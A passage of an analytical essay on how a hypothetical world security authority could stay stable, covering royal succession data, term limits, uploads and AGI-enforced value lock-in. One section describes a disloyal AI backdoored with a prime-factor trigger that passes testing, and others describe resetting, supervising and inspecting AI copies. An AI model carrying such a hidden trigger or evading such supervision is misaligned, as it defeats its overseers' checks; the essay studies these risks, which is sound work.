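Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, tested an old proposal that letting the eldest son inherit would solve both problems. Everyone knows who comes next, and the heir is young enough to wait for his father to die. They used the fates of 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 to compare this rule, *primogeniture*, with two others. In elective monarchies, a small elite chose the king, usually from one family. Under *agnatic seniority*, the crown passed to the ruler's eldest brother,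 who was often nearly as old as the ruler and so could not wait as long as a son could.

| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Lost the throne to domestic enemies | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign, in years | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age gap between ruler and successor, in years | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |

The monarchs counted as overthrown include those who were murdered, forced to abdicate or killed in civil war. Dividing the average reign by the share of monarchs overthrown gives one overthrow for every 135 years of rule under primogeniture, every 25 under election and every 16 under agnatic seniority. By 1801 every European monarchy had adopted primogeniture or fallen to foreign enemies. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, which summarizes a later book on 27 monarchies, reports that primogeniture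 was also associated with fewer civil wars at successions and with longer dynasties.

Some of the gap may have other causes, because life became safer for kings generally as primogeniture spread. Kokkonen and Sundell cite a study in which murders of rulers fell from 1.1 per hundred years of rule in the eleventh century to 0.19 in the eighteenth. They allowed for time trends and parliaments, compared each state with itself at different times, and still found a substantially lower risk under primogeniture. They counted a new succession law only once it had produced an heir who kept the throne for at least a year. This was meant to exclude laws that existed only on paper, but it may make primogeniture look slightly safer than it was, since a law that failed at the first succession would not count against it.

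Few people would want the head of a world security authority to inherit the post. Rousseau, whom Kokkonen and Sundell quote, thought that people had accepted the risk of children and imbeciles on the throne to avoid disputes over choosing good kings. The authority could still copy the features of hereditary succession that seem to prevent such disputes. Its charter could require the council to name the next director ten years ahead, from among staff much younger than the current director, and forbid it to reopen the choice except for proven misconduct. That would settle who comes next, but it would do little to ensure that the new director still cared about the authority's mandate.

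### Elected and rotating leaders

Medieval elections were held when a king died, and the winner ruled for life. Modern elections come at fixed dates, and the losers are left unharmed and can stand again. Their safety matters because fear makes succession struggles worse. Montesquieu observed that where the line of succession is unclear, contenders have more reason to be ambitious, since they expect prison or death if somebody else wins.

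Regular turnover also limits the damage from a bad choice. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950. The average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55, which he attributes to regular turnover. If the heads of a world authority obeyed an eight-year term limit, an incompetent or malevolent one would be gone within eight years.

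A ruler might not step down when his term ends. A term limit, like the limits on a Roman dictator, lasts only as long as someone can enforce it. A ruling party can keep up rotation for a long time without real democracy, as Mexico's PRI did through a series of peaceful successions. But Naked Capitalism's *Economists Shocked That China Invalidates Their Pet View That Economic Liberalization Producers* (2018) quotes The Economist's report that Xi Jinping would change China's constitution so that he could rule for as long as he chose.

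Regular changes of leadership can change the authority's mandate even when everyone obeys the rules. After a century without an attack, a candidate who promised to halve the number of inspectors could win a fair election, even though the cut would not correct any mistake. Elections are much better at correcting mistakes that people can see within a term or two, such as corruption and needless cruelty, than at correcting neglect of a danger that appears once in several centuries.

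Small changes can also add up. Suppose each new head starts from the predecessor's reading of the mandate and shifts it by a typical amount in a random direction. After *n* handovers, the typical distance from the original reading is √*n* shifts. Over a thousand years, 40-year terms produce 25 handovers and a typical distance of five shifts, while eight-year terms produce 125 handovers and a distance of about eleven. With shorter terms, a bad leader therefore leaves sooner, but the reading drifts further unless each new head starts from the founders' text instead of the predecessor's reading.

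### If rulers stopped ageing

Stalin had a research programme meant to make him immortal, and Caplan has estimated an 80 per cent chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if it had worked. *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) reports this figure and an estimate from Sandberg that points the other way. Sandberg used databases of political leaders to model how age affects the risk of losing power. When he removed the effect of ageing, authoritarian rulers' average time in power rose by only four years, from about twelve.

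He explains that relatively few dictators die at home in bed. A new dictator has many enemies and is at high risk of losing power. The risk falls as he gets rid of them, then slowly rises again, partly because he is growing old. Most dictators eventually lose power to the dangerous people around them, and a cure for ageing would not remove those people. The figure of four years is rough, because it comes from what Sandberg called "a little statistical model" that he had been playing with.

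The two estimates look impossible to reconcile. If unageing dictators ruled for an average of 16 years and faced a constant risk, one of them would have about a 2 per cent chance of surviving the 65 years between Stalin's death and the interview. For the chance to be 80 per cent, the risk has to be about 0.34 per cent per year, some eighteen times lower. (That happens to be the average empire's yearly chance of ending, and it would give an immortal Stalin an expected reign of about 290 years, which is dreadful but well short of forever.)

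Both men could still be right, because Sandberg's figure is an average and could hide large gains for a few dictators like Stalin. If 98 dictators out of a hundred gained nothing from immortality and the other two gained two centuries each, the average gain would be four years. Some evidence suggests that established rulers differ from the average. *A very grim portrait* (Meduza, 2023), an interview, describes research on personalist leaders, who can fall to coups early on but after 20 years in office are most likely to leave by dying. A cure for ageing would make the most difference to these long-serving rulers, including Stalin.

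The average also comes from a world in which dictators have foreign enemies and cannot watch everyone around them. If the risks from ageing and from everything else are constant and independent, an average reign of 12 years with ageing and 16 without it implies a yearly risk of about 2.1 per cent from ageing and 6.25 per cent from everything else. If surveillance and the absence of rivals reduced only the non-ageing risk, stopping ageing would lengthen the average reign by much more than four years.

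| Risk from everything except ageing | Average rule with ageing | Average rule without ageing |
|---|---|---|
| As in Sandberg's estimate | 12 years | 16 years |
| Ten times lower | 37 years | 160 years |
| A hundred times lower | 47 years | 1,600 years |

The numbers are only illustrative, because the real risk of dying from ageing is not constant. But they show why Sandberg's result offers limited reassurance about a world authority. Ageing matters little when most rulers lose power for other reasons first, and an authority with total surveillance would be designed to prevent most of those other causes.

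A very long life would have advantages if the director were faithful. There would be few handovers to go wrong, and a director who remembered the plague that led to the authority's creation might not grow complacent about the next one. But it would bring back the crown-prince problem in its worst form. A mortal king's eldest son could wait to inherit, but an ageless director's deputy would inherit only if the director resigned or died by violence or accident, and every ambitious person in the organization would know it. If an accident killed the director after eight hundred years, nobody would have any experience of a handover. Sandberg's own remedy for people who refuse to leave is term limits, perhaps of a century in any one job.

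### Copies and designed successors

A ruler who existed as software would not have to fear accidents. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines a Stalin who, in the 1950s, either uploads his mind (so that a computer runs a working copy of it) or trains an AGI to imitate his personality very closely. He then makes copies until every member of the Politburo, the police and the army is one of them. MacAskill thinks such a regime could persist indefinitely if nobody outside interfered, and a world authority would have nobody outside it to interfere.

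Copying a ruler would address two weaknesses. Backups would make the death of any one copy unimportant, and a staff of copies would include none of the reluctant officers who have stopped so many coups. But the copies would share blind spots even more completely than the crews at Minot did, so anyone who learned to deceive one inspector could deceive them all.

It is also unclear whether copies of Stalin would get along. Copies of a person would agree on a goal like suppressing smallpox, but if that person wanted to be in charge, each copy would want the top job for himself. They might feel that any copy's rule was their own, but nobody knows, and Stalin's treatment of his closest colleagues gives reason for doubt. Copying a ruler would be safest when his aims were least selfish, but selfish people are probably the keenest to copy themselves.

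The third technical solution is to let leaders be replaced but control who replaces them. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and he thinks parents may eventually be able to do the same for biological children. An authority could then design successors who cared about the mandate as much as its founders did. Handovers would be much less dangerous because every candidate would want the same thing, and a disputed succession would be about little more than who got the office.

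It would also hand down the founders' mistakes. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and a new generation with better views takes over. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way, and may need new people whose moral views nobody has fixed too firmly in advance. If so, designing the next generation could entrench the morality of the day even without a dictator. Sandberg says tests of Planck's claim have produced mixed results, and the moral version is harder to test.

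The worry holds even if Planck was wrong about physicists. In 1700, courts in much of Europe still tortured suspects to obtain confessions. An authority founded then might have designed inspectors who were tireless, incorruptible and unable to see anything wrong with torture. A narrow mandate would not prevent this, because even a body that only suppresses weapons has to decide how to treat the people it suspects.

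One strong argument for technical solutions is that each mortal successor is another chance to choose badly. In the earlier example, a 5 per cent risk at each appointment grew to 71 per cent over five centuries. With a single undying head, the authority would run that risk only once, although his values might still change over the millennia. If the choice went wrong, however, the authority could not rely on his death to end his rule.

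Founders who preferred mortal leaders would have trouble keeping them mortal once technology could extend life indefinitely. Every leader would have to decline it and retire on time, because a single malevolent leader who used it would have no successor.

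## Keeping the mandate unchanged

Founders who trusted no leader could try to build the mandate into machines. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that people could use AGI to create institutions that competently pursued almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. One of its examples is an institution that enforces a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. If this is right, the authority's founders could prevent *value drift*, an unintended change over time in the goals that an institution acts on.

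### What the claim requires

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is feasible, and they say little about how likely anyone is to build one. They assume AGI of roughly human ability, so their argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. They also assume that the builders would spend heavily on stability, and that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers would agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. Even then, the institution might not be possible as soon as AGI arrived, because designing systems with the right stabilizing features could take longer.

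They call two parts of the argument solid: that an institution could preserve the information that defines its goals, and that once dominant it could survive disasters and rebels. They are less certain that designers could give AI systems the intended goals and keep those goals from changing. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but admit that they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They think it "more likely than not" that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

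They are especially confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because a civilization that cared only about stability could stop growing and inventing altogether. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless it meets aliens, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent.

These are probabilities that a very durable institution can exist, so they don't directly measure the hazard rate of one that somebody builds. But the authority's prospects over a million years depend mainly on whether an exceptionally durable institution is possible, and Finnveden and colleagues at least describe how one might work.

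### A mandate that can answer questions

A written charter contains very little of what its writers thought. Finnveden and colleagues use the Bible as an example. Its writers have influenced the world far more than people who lived before writing, but they recorded too little of their views for anyone to find out what they would have thought about a moral problem created by a new technology.

With AGI, founders could leave behind a mind that officials could consult, as well as a written mandate. If scientists learned to emulate human brains on computers, officials could ask the emulated founders about any proposed ban. But copies of the same person might disagree, and human values change with age, hunger and social pressure. Finnveden and colleagues expect a newly designed AGI to preserve the mandate better. It would discuss edge cases with the founders at length and store a huge amount of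 data about them, so that it could predict their views on cases they had never discussed.

This might also help rival powers found the authority. They often cannot strike a bargain because neither trusts the other to keep it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then give those systems the military means to enforce it.

A keeper that could explain what the founders meant by "weapon" would be a large improvement on a charter that only contained the word. But the founders could correct its predictions of what they would say only while they were alive. After they died, nobody could be sure whether a surprising ruling was a mistake or matched what they would have said.

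### Copies and majorities

Preserving the keeper exactly is the easiest part of the plan. Suppose the founders store five copies in different places. Once a year, machines compare them and overwrite any copy that differs from the majority. Each copy has a 1 per cent chance of corruption between repairs, and the copies fail independently. The majority then goes wrong only if at least three copies fail in the same year, which has a probability of

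10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵

or about 1 in 100,000. (This is slightly pessimistic, because it assumes that the corrupted copies all agree with one another.)

| Copies | Average time between failures | Chance of a million years without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | Effectively zero |
| 3 | 3,400 years | Effectively zero |
| 5 | 100,000 years | 0.005% |
| 7 | 2.9 million years | 71% |
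| 9 | 82 million years | 99% |

Each extra pair of copies makes failure roughly thirty times rarer, so a few more hard drives could keep the mandate's text unchanged for longer than any dynasty has lasted.

Someone in the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in* asked how much storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years with less than a 1 per cent chance of error. The reply starts from a published error rate for computer memory of about 1.5 errors per 100 billion bits per day. At that rate, a single unprotected bit has a 0.4 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. If a computer stored three copies of every bit and corrected them daily by majority vote, the petabyte would still pick up about a million errors. With five copies, the chance of no errors is about 99.99 per cent.

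Earthquakes and careless technicians could still destroy a whole drive, so the reply adds five sites, each with a 0.1 per cent chance per day of losing its data and each restored within a day. The total is 25 petabytes of storage for one petabyte of data. Another commenter wondered whether a civilization would give up 96 per cent of its storage to avoid drift, but only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers, would need this much protection.

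Computers can also make mistakes while they calculate. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable computer out of unreliable parts. Engineers divide the calculation into steps, run each step on several pieces of hardware, and pass the most common answer on to the next step. Finnveden and colleagues report that a calculation of *w* steps then needs a number of operations proportional to *w* log *w*, so the extra work is modest. If the number of steps goes up from a million to a billion, the number of operations grows 1,500-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

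All these results assume that errors are independent. If a single cause corrupts every copy together at a rate of *c* per year, the failure rate cannot fall below *c*, however many copies there are. For example, the copies might all run on software with the same flaw, or one official might hold the passwords to all of them. With nine copies and a *c* of one in a million, the authority would have a 36 per cent chance of keeping the mandate intact for a million years. Another thousand copies would raise the chance to only 37 per cent. Nobody could measure a *c* this small in advance, so the founders would have to understand the system well enough to be sure they had removed every shared cause of failure.

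### Reloading the original

The stored keeper would do nothing by itself. Other AI systems would have to inspect the laboratories and learn about new tricks, and what they learned might change them. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill summarizes how a dominant power could use AGI to enforce a constitution in spite of this:

1. Its designers align an AGI with the constitution, so that the AGI understands it and has the goal of enforcing it.
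2. They give the AGI the power to do so. It could run the country directly. Alternatively, every military and police robot could obey the constitution, stop people from building robots that don't, and consult the AGI whenever the meaning is in dispute.
3. They store copies of its weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, in several locations.
4. They reload the original AGI to check that the systems doing the enforcement still have their original goals as they learn.

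MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court. But in 1791, three years after the states ratified it, Hamilton argued that the constitution allowed Congress to charter a national bank, and Madison argued that it didn't. In 1816 Madison, by then president, signed a law chartering one. The ghosts would therefore disagree, and somebody would have to decide whether to consult the Madison of 1791 or the Madison of 1816.

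Finnveden and colleagues describe the enforcement in more detail. The institution would often reset systems with simple jobs to a well-tested state, before they had much time to change. A system that needed years of experience would work under less experienced supervisors, who might not understand everything it did but could stop anything catastrophic. For example, a system doing research would need approval for every new design from copies of itself that had spent much less time on the subject. For important decisions, the institution would start several fresh copies of the original system, give them different summaries of the evidence in different orders, and let them argue.

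Resetting should help a lot, because small changes cannot build up between fresh copies as they can between successive human leaders. But a fresh copy knows nothing about what has happened since the original was made. Ten thousand years after the founding, it might have to learn a new science, a new economy and perhaps a new language before it could rule on anything. Learning all this could change its values, and someone has to choose what to teach it.

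Voting is also less reliable for judgement than for storage. It corrects random errors well but makes a shared bias worse. Suppose a slight bias in the original gives each copy a 55 per cent chance of ruling wrongly on some new type of case. The chance that the majority is wrong is then 84 per cent with 101 copies and over 99.9 per cent with 1,001.

Waking, interrogating and erasing human minds in this way would be appalling, and doing it to AI systems might also be wrong if they can suffer. Finnveden and colleagues accept that such an institution could be a moral catastrophe, but they think designers may be able to build minds that the process would not harm.

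### Whether the machines would be loyal

Everything so far assumes that the original AGI has the goals its designers intended. In 2023 Finnveden and colleagues wrote that people knew less about how to predict and control advanced AI than they did about humans. They suspect that people could solve this problem with enough time and effort, and note in the online discussion that even pessimists about AI tend to agree, but doubt that developers will have the time.

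A dominant authority would face an easier version of the problem than a company in a race. It could make do with human-level systems and ban any rival AI that was more capable but less trustworthy, so it could use slow and expensive methods. Its systems also would not need to share its founders' values exactly. Finnveden and colleagues think a system that enforced a weapons ban could differ from its creators on edge cases, as long as it stopped every flagrant use of such weapons and rarely interfered with normal life.

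However many emergencies testers simulated, they would still miss a disloyal system that behaved perfectly until it saw something they could not fake. The two prime factors of an enormous number could serve as this trigger, because a computer can check them instantly by multiplication, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time. A dishonest developer could choose the two primes himself, build the trigger into the design, and later use the primes to activate it in any machine made from that design.

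Finnveden and colleagues answer that the authority could closely supervise a system whenever the system received an unfamiliar input, and could also read its internal computations. Researchers at OpenAI had worked out a small part of one neural network in great detail, with a lot of work. People could not study a whole large network this way, but many copies of an AGI might. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution that chose its systems partly for their readability would more likely than not succeed. They acknowledge arguments that intelligent AI may be impossible to read.

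Founders would probably have to settle all this before they handed over control. If they got it wrong, they could not count on returning to ordinary human government, because the machines would already control the weapons and the surveillance. An authority set up in a hurry, after a first attack or a few days' warning, would be least able to wait for good enough inspection tools.

### Faithful copies that still change

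Error correction restores a damaged copy to its earlier state. It does nothing about changes that happen when the software is working properly, such as learning.

If designers could keep an AI's goals in a separate file, they could protect it by storing enough copies and let the rest of the system learn freely. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking instead, so new experience can change them. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik suggests that AGI may also resemble a society of interacting parts, with no overall goal that anyone could isolate and protect. He also points out that programmers can rewrite software much faster than human brains change. Without strong precautions, AGI might therefore speed up value drift.

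Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on systems that repeatedly modify themselves. If each modification has an independent chance of going wrong, a system that makes a billion of them will almost certainly go wrong at some point unless that chance is tiny. To have an even chance of making them all without an error, the risk per modification has to be below about 0.7 in a billion. Yudkowsky's solution is AI that proves each change correct before making it. Tomasik doubts this is practical for the kind of AI people are most likely to build, because its workings are too messy for proofs. The authority could avoid the problem by forbidding self-modification, but it might then fall behind the people it was supposed to watch.

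In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Robin Hanson makes the more general objection that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can in principle last forever, but their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't die either, but it still rots. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a long life is enough to keep values stable. It is less effective against Finnveden and colleagues, because no city has ever been able to restore its founders from stored copies. Software also changes mainly because its owners change it. A program from 1985 still does what it did then if someone keeps a machine that can run it, although it may no longer be useful.

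According to Tomasik, Hanson thinks the values of a group of AIs would drift even if each AI's values were well protected, because competition would favour some values over others. A singleton would avoid much of this because it would have no rivals. But one of the proposed remedies for decay was to make the authority's inspection services compete, which could bring the problem back. If the service that reported the most violations won the biggest budget, the authority might slowly fill with inspectors who were too ready to see violations.

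Goals can also change when the world turns out to be different from what the people who set them believed. An AI's goals refer to things in its model of the world, and it may later adopt a better model in which those things do not exist. The researcher Peter de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*. Suppose that founders in 1750 had banned any device that released a dangerous amount of phlogiston, a substance that chemists then thought burning things gave off. A few decades later, chemists concluded that phlogiston did not exist. Taken literally, the ban would then forbid nothing. It could also be read as applying to large fires, or to every reaction with oxygen, including breathing. Preserving the founders' exact words would not settle which reading to use.

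### A weapon the founders never imagined

Suppose the authority's charter bans weapons of mass destruction, which it defines as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "and any other device that can kill a million people". Three centuries later, five billion people have brain implants that protect them from dementia. A student discovers that a sound pattern makes the implants erase their owners' knowledge of language. Anyone with a loudspeaker can play it, and recordings would spread around the world in a day.

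The pattern is probably legal under the charter's definition, because it is not obviously a device and doesn't kill anyone directly. But the founders wanted to stop small groups from devastating civilization, and the student could do that. Officials therefore start a new copy of the keeper, which they have to brief because it has no information about the implants.

One official explains to the keeper that a short recording could leave five billion people unable to speak, read or follow instructions, and that hospitals and farms would stop working. The keeper rules that the ban applies. A second official explains to another copy of the keeper, just as accurately, that people chose to have these implants, that the manufacturer is responsible for the fault, and that enforcing a ban would require the authority to screen every sound anyone plays. This copy rules that the founders never meant to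 give the authority so much power.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs of value drift, but they don't help much here. The first is that a ruling plainly contradicts the original values, but the founders stated no view on a case like this. The second is that a less informed copy, after hearing a fair summary, feels sure that someone has broken a rule it never wanted broken. A copy from the founding might well be horrified to hear that the authority now listens to all recorded sound, but that could mean either that the authority has drifted or that the copy does not yet understand the danger. The third sign is that the ruling depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments. That sign is present, but it shows only that the keeper's answer is unreliable, not which answer is correct.

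Finnveden and colleagues say that in such cases a cautious institution could choose an option that is imperfect but certainly not catastrophic, but the authority may not have one here. If it allows the sound, civilization could collapse. If it bans the implants, billions of people lose their protection from dementia. If it screens all sound, it gains a power that anyone who later captured the authority would want, and it sets a precedent for controlling anything that affects people's minds. A later council could use that precedent against a film that persuaded a billion people to change their religion.

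Tolerating mistakes on edge cases is reasonable in the authority's first decades, when most dangerous technologies are ones its founders knew, but much less so over a long period. After a thousand years of invention, most threats might be of kinds the founders never considered, and a keeper reliable only on familiar cases would be unreliable in most of its work.

### Freezing or revising

The surest way to avoid difficult cases is to prevent them from arising. Finnveden and colleagues describe increasingly extreme ways to do this. The institution could use simple AI systems to recognize troublesome arguments and keep them away from all its other AI systems. It could end any philosophical inquiry that might change values. At the extreme, it could halt technology and all social change so that no case arose that the founders had not already decided.

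This last resort is one reason they are so confident about stability over millions of years. But it would mean permanent stagnation, which is an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's terms, so the best-supported part of their claim is of little use to anyone who wants the authority to be safe as well as faithful. Stagnation would also eventually end the stability, because a civilization that stopped inventing too early could not leave the Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

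Freezing the mandate would also preserve its founders' mistakes. A keeper with a mind can correct some of them by learning new facts. For example, the founders might exempt vaccine research because they believe no vaccine can spread by itself. If somebody later made one that did, the keeper could work out that the founders would want to close the exemption. Moral mistakes are harder to correct, because the keeper would judge them by the values its founders gave it. A fresh copy of an inspector designed in 1700 to approve of torture, for instance, would still approve of it today.

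One critic in the online discussion doubts that freezing would work even if people accepted its drawbacks. The critic imagines a civilization that has fixed pleasure as its only goal. One of its AIs finds a convincing argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. But the argument relies on a flaw in reasoning that all the AIs share, and the design produces something else. Voting would not catch the error, and the critic does not see how anyone could build a filter that reliably blocked such arguments. In the authority's case, every inspector might accept a similar argument that a deadly pathogen was harmless.

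The reply is that an "unreasonably conservative" civilization could have most of its AIs do narrow jobs, a few work on technology, and none do anything resembling ethics. It adds that this seems like a bad idea. The critic answers that new technology often raises philosophical questions, such as how to use it safely, so nobody could stop philosophy while letting technology continue. The critic also says that feasibility matters less than how much value would be lost. If the only workable method of preserving values destroyed 99 per cent of the future's potential value, its feasibility would be little reason to use it.

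The alternative is to let the authority revise its mandate. Finnveden and colleagues think it could plausibly be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. But reflection is hard to tell from drift. Suppose that after two hundred years without an attack, the keepers conclude that the founders exaggerated the danger of plagues, so they halve the inspections. They may have learned something true, or they may be underestimating the danger because they have been so successful at preventing it. They would give the same reasons and feel equally sure of them in either case.

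The authority could reduce this uncertainty by repeating its deliberations under many different conditions and having a wide range of people and AI systems review the arguments. According to the reply in the online discussion, a competent civilization that tried hard to reach correct answers would probably succeed where such answers exist, but one attached to its current views would be less likely to. If moral reasoning leads all careful thinkers to the same conclusions, an authority that kept reflecting would reach them too, whatever its founders had wanted. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their main claim would then be true only of institutions that refused to think about certain questions.

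A commenter on Paul Christiano's *Decoupling deliberation from competition* fears that reflection may go badly in a world without rivals, because standards of reasoning may drift at random and nobody knows how to prevent it. The commenter suggests that today's standards came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them in order to compete. This is a historical conjecture, but the concern would apply fully to the authority, which would have no rivals.

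MacAskill hopes that humanity will spend centuries working out what it values before it does anything irreversible, and accepts that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much. He also thinks that any central power strong enough to protect such a long debate could end it and impose its own conclusions. An authority created for security would have that power, even though its mandate did not include overseeing the debate.

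Tomasik leans towards thinking that goal preservation is hard, though he allows that someone may find a clever solution. Even then, he expects values to drift so much beforehand that those preserved may be almost completely alien to people today. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, takes lock-in more seriously and finds it frightening by default. He imagines virtual worlds, populated by digital people, that reset themselves whenever some key feature changes. He would accept certain kinds of lock-in, such as permanent protection for human rights, and describes an alternative in which people deliberately maintain diversity and even some randomness. He says he is far from confident in his thinking on this.

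Karnofsky also points out that a society can freeze its values at any time but may never get the chance to reconsider once it has. This asymmetry would make it hard to keep the mandate open to revision. Suppose that each year there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the authority's leaders will permanently close the mandate to change, perhaps because they fear what their successors might do to it. The chance that some leaders will have closed it is 63 per cent after a thousand years and over 99 per cent after five thousand. The authority would then be stuck with the version in force at the time, which might be very different from the one its founders wrote.

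## Rebels, emigrants, disasters and distance

An authority with loyal machines and an unchanging mandate would still face threats. Some of its subjects would want to overthrow it, and others to get away from it. Asteroids and volcanoes would also threaten it.

### Why a rebellion would probably fail

Finnveden and colleagues argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that nobody on Earth could overthrow a *dominant institution*, their term for one that has uncontested military and economic power, can make any number of loyal AI agents, and tries to stay in power for as long as possible.

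Past rulers depended on their subjects, who could bring a government down by going on strike or refusing to fight. A dominant institution would use its own agents to run the army, power stations and factories, so people could not harm it by refusing to cooperate. They would have to attack it, and it could assign an agent to watch each of them around the clock.

A serious attack takes several steps, and the watchers might notice any of them. Suppose a plot takes five steps, and each step has a 10 per cent chance of going unnoticed. If these chances are independent, one plot in 100,000 succeeds. Bostrom's figure of one person in a million gives about 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them tries once, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 8 per cent. The institution could also learn from each failed plot.

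Finnveden and colleagues think one watcher per person is far more than the institution would need. It might have to control only three things:

- *Weapons.* Nobody else could have enough force to defeat the institution or hold out against it. A rival army would be easy to spot. Saboteurs would need a weapon that worked worldwide, because the institution would keep copies of everything important in many places, and any civilization that wants to survive has to suppress such weapons anyway.
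- *Escape.* People who left its territory could build a rival civilization.
- *Possibly some ideas.* Loyal machines would not care whether people wanted a revolution. But the institution might have to suppress arguments that could change the machines' goals, or research into AI more capable than its own.

Their main doubt is about cyberattacks. A hack that disables one government's computers today leaves other governments working, but in a centralized world it might disable everything at once. Extra copies of the system would not help if they shared the flaw the hacker used. If the authority ran several independent systems instead, a hacker who took over one might turn it against the rest. The argument also assumes the machines are loyal and does not cover a coup by the people who command them.

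### What it would cost to watch everyone

Finnveden and colleagues use prices from 2022, when eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $10 an hour to rent. They thought eight chips probably had enough computing power to match a human brain. At that price, one artificial watcher would have cost about $88,000 a year, and eight billion of them about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the world's annual output. There were only enough chips for a few million watchers.

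The price has since fallen. In 2025 cloud companies commonly rented out Nvidia's H100, which is roughly three times as fast as the A100, for $2 to $3 an hour. At that price the same watcher cost about $5 to $8 an hour, and watching everyone would still have cost three to five times the world's economic output.

The case for affordability therefore depends on future prices. To match the $140 per person per year that Bostrom estimated for his surveillance collars, the 2022 price would have to fall about 600-fold. The price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so this would take 11 years at the fastest rate and 36 at the slowest. Finnveden and colleagues also expect AGI to make the world much richer and AI systems much more numerous than people, so that one AI watcher per person would use only a small fraction of the economy.

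This is plausible, but it would not help an authority that had to start before computing became so cheap. Such an authority would need something cheaper, like Bostrom's collars. If it also halted technological progress to keep its mandate stable, computing might never become cheap enough.

### Whether policing creates rebels

Ćirković conjectures that repression radicalizes people. He warns of a vicious circle in which stronger policing creates more plotters and so increases the threat it was meant to reduce.

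Better detection can outweigh a large increase in the number of plotters. In the example above, a rise from 8,000 plotters to 80,000 would raise the chance of a successful attack from 8 to 55 per cent. But if the same surveillance also halved the chance that any one step went unnoticed, from 10 to 5 per cent, about one plot in three million would succeed. The overall chance of a successful attack would then be 2.5 per cent, lower than before the crackdown.

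This works because a plotter has to escape notice five times. If the weapon takes only one step, such as playing a recording, halving the chance of escape only halves the number of successful attacks, and ten times as many attackers would far outweigh that. More plotters would also make every lapse in surveillance more dangerous. So heavy policing might well be counterproductive against the easiest weapons, which are the strongest reason for having an authority.

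Ćirković wants governments to try to deradicalize people. He suggests that opponents of totalitarianism may be easier to win back than other extremists, because their opposition probably reflects some moral sense, but he has no data on this. Milder policing would not remove the threat entirely. In the novel he uses as an example, the scientist's main ally is an American billionaire who turned against humanity because of environmental ideology, not repression.

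Alexander Wendt argues that people and states struggle until they win recognition. If he is right, a world empire that refused to recognize its subjects as equals would be unstable. It might hold them down by force for a long time, but they would keep resisting.

An automated authority could survive that resistance, because it would not need its subjects' labour or obedience. They might resent it for a million years without being able to bring it down. MacAskill also raises the possibility that it could design later generations to approve of it. Such people would not have the recognition Wendt has in mind, but they would probably not rebel.

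Wendt's objection is stronger for an authority that still relies on human staff, who would share the grievances of the people they police. Even an automated authority would have fewer plotters to catch if people felt it treated them as citizens. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change the system by voting.

### Asteroids, volcanoes and plagues

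Toby Ord estimates the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If the risk stayed constant, the chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years, or 10,000 centuries, would be

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

The chance of lasting ten million years is about 0.005 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting even one million years, the authority would have to cut the risk almost tenfold, even if nothing else threatened it. Ord's figure also leaves out disasters from which civilization recovers. It would not count a volcanic winter that stopped inspections for ten years, but someone could release a plague in that time.

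An authority run by machines would be much harder to destroy. Biological plagues would not affect them. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes do most of their worldwide damage by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for years, killing plants and the animals that eat them. Finnveden and colleagues argue that machines could keep running without sunlight, on nuclear power or stored energy. Even the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, the largest to hit the Earth in the last hundred million years, did its global damage mainly through the atmosphere. Much larger objects could melt the planet's surface, but they are far rarer, and future technology could probably deflect asteroids.

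Computer viruses could in principle evolve by themselves, as biological viruses do, but evolution needs copying errors, and the error correction that protected the mandate would remove nearly all of them.

The authority's machines could survive a disaster that killed everyone they were supposed to protect. Continuing to inspect empty laboratories would then serve no purpose. The authority would therefore have to protect people as well as itself, which means deflecting asteroids and storing enough food for years without harvests.

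This supports Finnveden and colleagues' claim that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth. It could not stay there for many billions, however. As the Sun ages, plants and animals will probably die out within one to two billion years, and the Sun will probably swallow the planet in seven or eight billion. To last longer, the authority would have to move to other stars or carry out enormous engineering projects in space. A few neighbouring star systems would be enough for survival.

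### Beyond the reach of orders

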